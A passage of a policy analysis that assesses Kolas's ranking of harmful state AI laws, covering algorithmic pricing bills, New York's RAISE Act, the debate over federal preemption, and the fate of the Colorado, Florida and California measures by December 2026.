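The burden on small firms is the more persuasive part of the cost argument. Large companies can spread the expense of lawyers over many customers. Garmin, for example, has a whole team working on compliance with privacy and AI rules, which many smaller companies cannot afford, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a 2025 letter by Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, mostly state legislators, replies that compliance costs are trivial for trillion-dollar companies. That is true, but it does not address the burden on start-ups.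 A better answer is to exempt small firms, or to write laws that apply only to the largest developers, as the frontier model laws do.

### Algorithmic pricing

In *States Should Stop Trying to Regulate AI Pricing*, published by the R Street Institute in early 2026, Kolas and his co-author counted more than 50 pricing bills in 24 state legislatures during 2025, each with its own definitions and requirements. Some definitions were broad enough to cover happy-hour discounts. A Maine bill would have stopped grocery stores and restaurants from changing prices when demand changed. California restricted any "common pricing algorithm", a term that one expert thought might accidentally cover almost every market transaction.

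New York took a milder approach and required companies to tell customers when they use algorithmic pricing. The grocery delivery company Instacart suspended its use of data in price tests after pressure from officials, but in January the state's attorney general, Letitia James, still warned the company that it might have broken the law. She also called for further legislation.

Kolas would leave prices to competition. If one company overcharges, a rival can offer a better deal, and AI shopping agents may soon help customers find it. Where government must act, he prefers that federal antitrust officials do so, as they already have the tools to deal with price fixing.

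Antitrust law fits some of these cases better than others. Brennen and colleagues describe lawsuits over software that recommends rents to many landlords. The Biden administration estimated that coordinated rents cost tenants in affected apartments an average of $70 a month, or about $3.8 billion in 2023. The lawsuits support Kolas's view that officials can use existing law. But the law generally requires proof of an agreement, which is hard to find when landlords never speak to each other and only follow the same software. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Jersey City responded by restricting rent software that uses competitors' private data.

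A law against price fixing doesn't cover personalised pricing, because a store that uses a customer's data to charge them more than their neighbour has made no agreement with anyone. Groundwork Collaborative's *Shoppers' Bill of Rights* (2026) argues that online sellers can personalise prices without the customer finding out. That weakens the case for relying on competition, because shoppers who don't know they are paying extra have little reason to look elsewhere.

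A disclosure rule is the obvious remedy for someone who trusts markets, since it gives shoppers the information competition depends on. Kolas concedes that such rules are "less problematic" than price controls, but he worries that people would find different wording in each state confusing and would ignore repeated warnings, as they do with European cookie notices. These concerns are reasons to write one good notice, but they don't explain why New York's disclosure law belongs among the worst in the country, above a tax on robots.

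The Federal Trade Commission has since proposed a policy on personalised pricing. Withrow's *R Street Comments on FTC's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), submitted in September, discusses the proposal. A national policy could address Kolas's complaint about conflicting definitions, but it would not by itself remove the state laws.

### Catastrophic risks and the RAISE Act

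New York's RAISE Act and a similar California law concern disasters, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. Kolas argues that federal officials should handle these risks because they have more information and the security clearances needed to weigh the trade-offs.

According to Hayden, RAISE requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. It also forbids them from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which Hayden describes as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

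Kolas's argument is strongest against the ban on release, because deciding whether a model makes a biological attack unreasonably likely may well require classified knowledge that a state lacks. The argument is weaker against the other duties, since an attorney general doesn't need a security clearance to receive an incident report and could pass it to federal officials with clearance.

New York state senator Gonzalez and colleagues made the broader case for state action in a letter about a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. The sponsors of RAISE did not write the letter. Gonzalez and colleagues objected that the ban would block state laws making AI companies liable for catastrophic damage they contributed to, without replacing those laws. The same objection applies to Kolas's position as long as Congress does not legislate. Federal officials may be better qualified to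 judge these risks, but Congress would first have to give them that responsibility.

### Congress or the states

ACI and R Street call a national framework the "ideal solution". The signatories of the January letter asked for a temporary preemption of certain state AI laws while Congress works on that framework. They said that existing laws would continue to apply and that a time limit would keep Congress from locking in a permanent policy too early. They did not say how long the preemption should last.

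Gonzalez and colleagues call this kind of argument a false choice, because Congress has not passed a coherent federal law to replace the patchwork. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, likewise ask why Congress would restrain the states when it seems unable to act itself. A deadline might pressure Congress, but companies that benefited from the pause would have strong reason to lobby for an extension.

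Hayden, whose institute is conservative on family policy, accepts that preemption can be useful if Congress drafts it narrowly. He prefers a proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers.

None of these critics mentions Kolas. Winters and Weiland replied to Thierer before the ranking came out, as did Gonzalez and colleagues. Hayden was replying to the White House and its AI adviser, David Sacks.

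The strongest challenge to Kolas on this point comes from his own earlier work. He already preferred a federal law in 2023, but he distrusted Congress and turned to the states. His advice for the years when Congress does nothing has since changed. In 2026 he asked Congress to suspend state laws first and write the national rules later.

The change came after April 2024, when Hederman and Kolas warned that an "inconsistent patchwork" of state AI laws would favour the largest companies but still recommended that states coordinate through compacts. The number of states involved doesn't explain the change, since twelve had comprehensive privacy laws in August 2023 and, by Hayden's count, twelve had laws regulating AI developers or users at the end of 2025. Kolas could argue that AI changes faster than data collection does, or that it matters more to national security, which the January letter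 emphasises. Either would be a reason for a federal law, but pausing state laws without one still means depending on the institution he distrusted.

He still sees some role for states. *AI Policy Contagion* accepts that they will lead until Congress acts, and the ALEC bills offer them a common text, similar to what he wanted for privacy.

### Who has used the ranking

ALEC cited the ranking to promote its own model bills, which it also collected in a toolkit (ALEC, 2026). Kolas in turn recommended the toolkit. This helps both organisations reach legislators, but because the report praises ALEC, ALEC's praise for it is not independent support.

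Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* used the ranking to argue against the state's 2025 AI law. The group had already opposed the bill during the legislative session unless lawmakers made substantial changes. The paper's own strongest evidence was an official estimate that the law would cost Texas taxpayers more than $25 million over two years. Lawmakers did narrow the bill, which at first closely resembled broader proposals in other states. Hayden notes that under the final version, unequal results for different groups are not enough to prove that a company intended to discriminate.

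Louisiana legislators were still considering AI bills when Bendily wrote *Louisiana's AI bills should avoid the pitfalls of the 'Terrible Ten'* for the Pelican Institute, a free-market group that had signed the January letter with ACI. Bendily compared House Bill 734 to Florida's Bill of Rights and House Bill 791 to Colorado's law, and recommended bills against specific harms such as deepfake pornography and fraudulent robocalls. This is the most practical use of the ranking so far, because it applied the ranking's warnings to specific bills while legislators could still change them. Bendily also supported disclosure more than Kolas did, writing that telling people when they are dealing with AI can prevent deception.

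### The measures by December 2026

Colorado's law has changed the most. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while warning that it would create "a complex compliance regime", and legislators later delayed enforcement until 30 June 2026. By June 2026 they had passed a replacement. Kyle Shannon, a technology entrepreneur who had testified against the original law, wrote in The Colorado Sun that the new version requires fewer and narrower audits, defines its terms more clearly and applies to fewer start-ups.

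Kolas had predicted this kind of "buyer's remorse", and he was right about Colorado. Shannon cites an estimate that the original law put 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion of the state's output at risk by 2030, but nobody can test that forecast now that the state has rewritten the law. Shannon agrees with Kolas that Congress should write a national framework. But he likens the new law to California's "gold-standard" AI rules, while Kolas ranks two California measures among the worst in the country. Colorado's legislators corrected their mistake without federal preemption, which is a point in favour of letting states experiment.

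Florida's bill was in trouble by March 2026. Governor Ron DeSantis supported it, but many lawmakers doubted that the state should regulate so aggressively or go against the Trump administration. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had asked legislators to fix the labelling rules in the AI Transparency Act before they took effect, because he worried about users' privacy. Kolas counts both as further cases of remorse. The New York pricing law remained in dispute, and in October the R Street Institute was still campaigning against such laws with its *Consumers May Emerge as Collateral Damage when Lawmakers Target Algorithmic Pricing* (2026).

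Federal preemption has made less progress than Kolas wanted. Two attempts failed in Congress in 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a review of burdensome state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress to enact. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their proposal had support from both parties and was close to the temporary pause in the January letter. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

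The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, and Colorado's law was the subject of a court fight. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November midterms but thinks Congress could now pass a federal standard with tougher oversight. Such a standard would give Kolas the single set of rules he wants, but it might include some of the requirements he has opposed this year.
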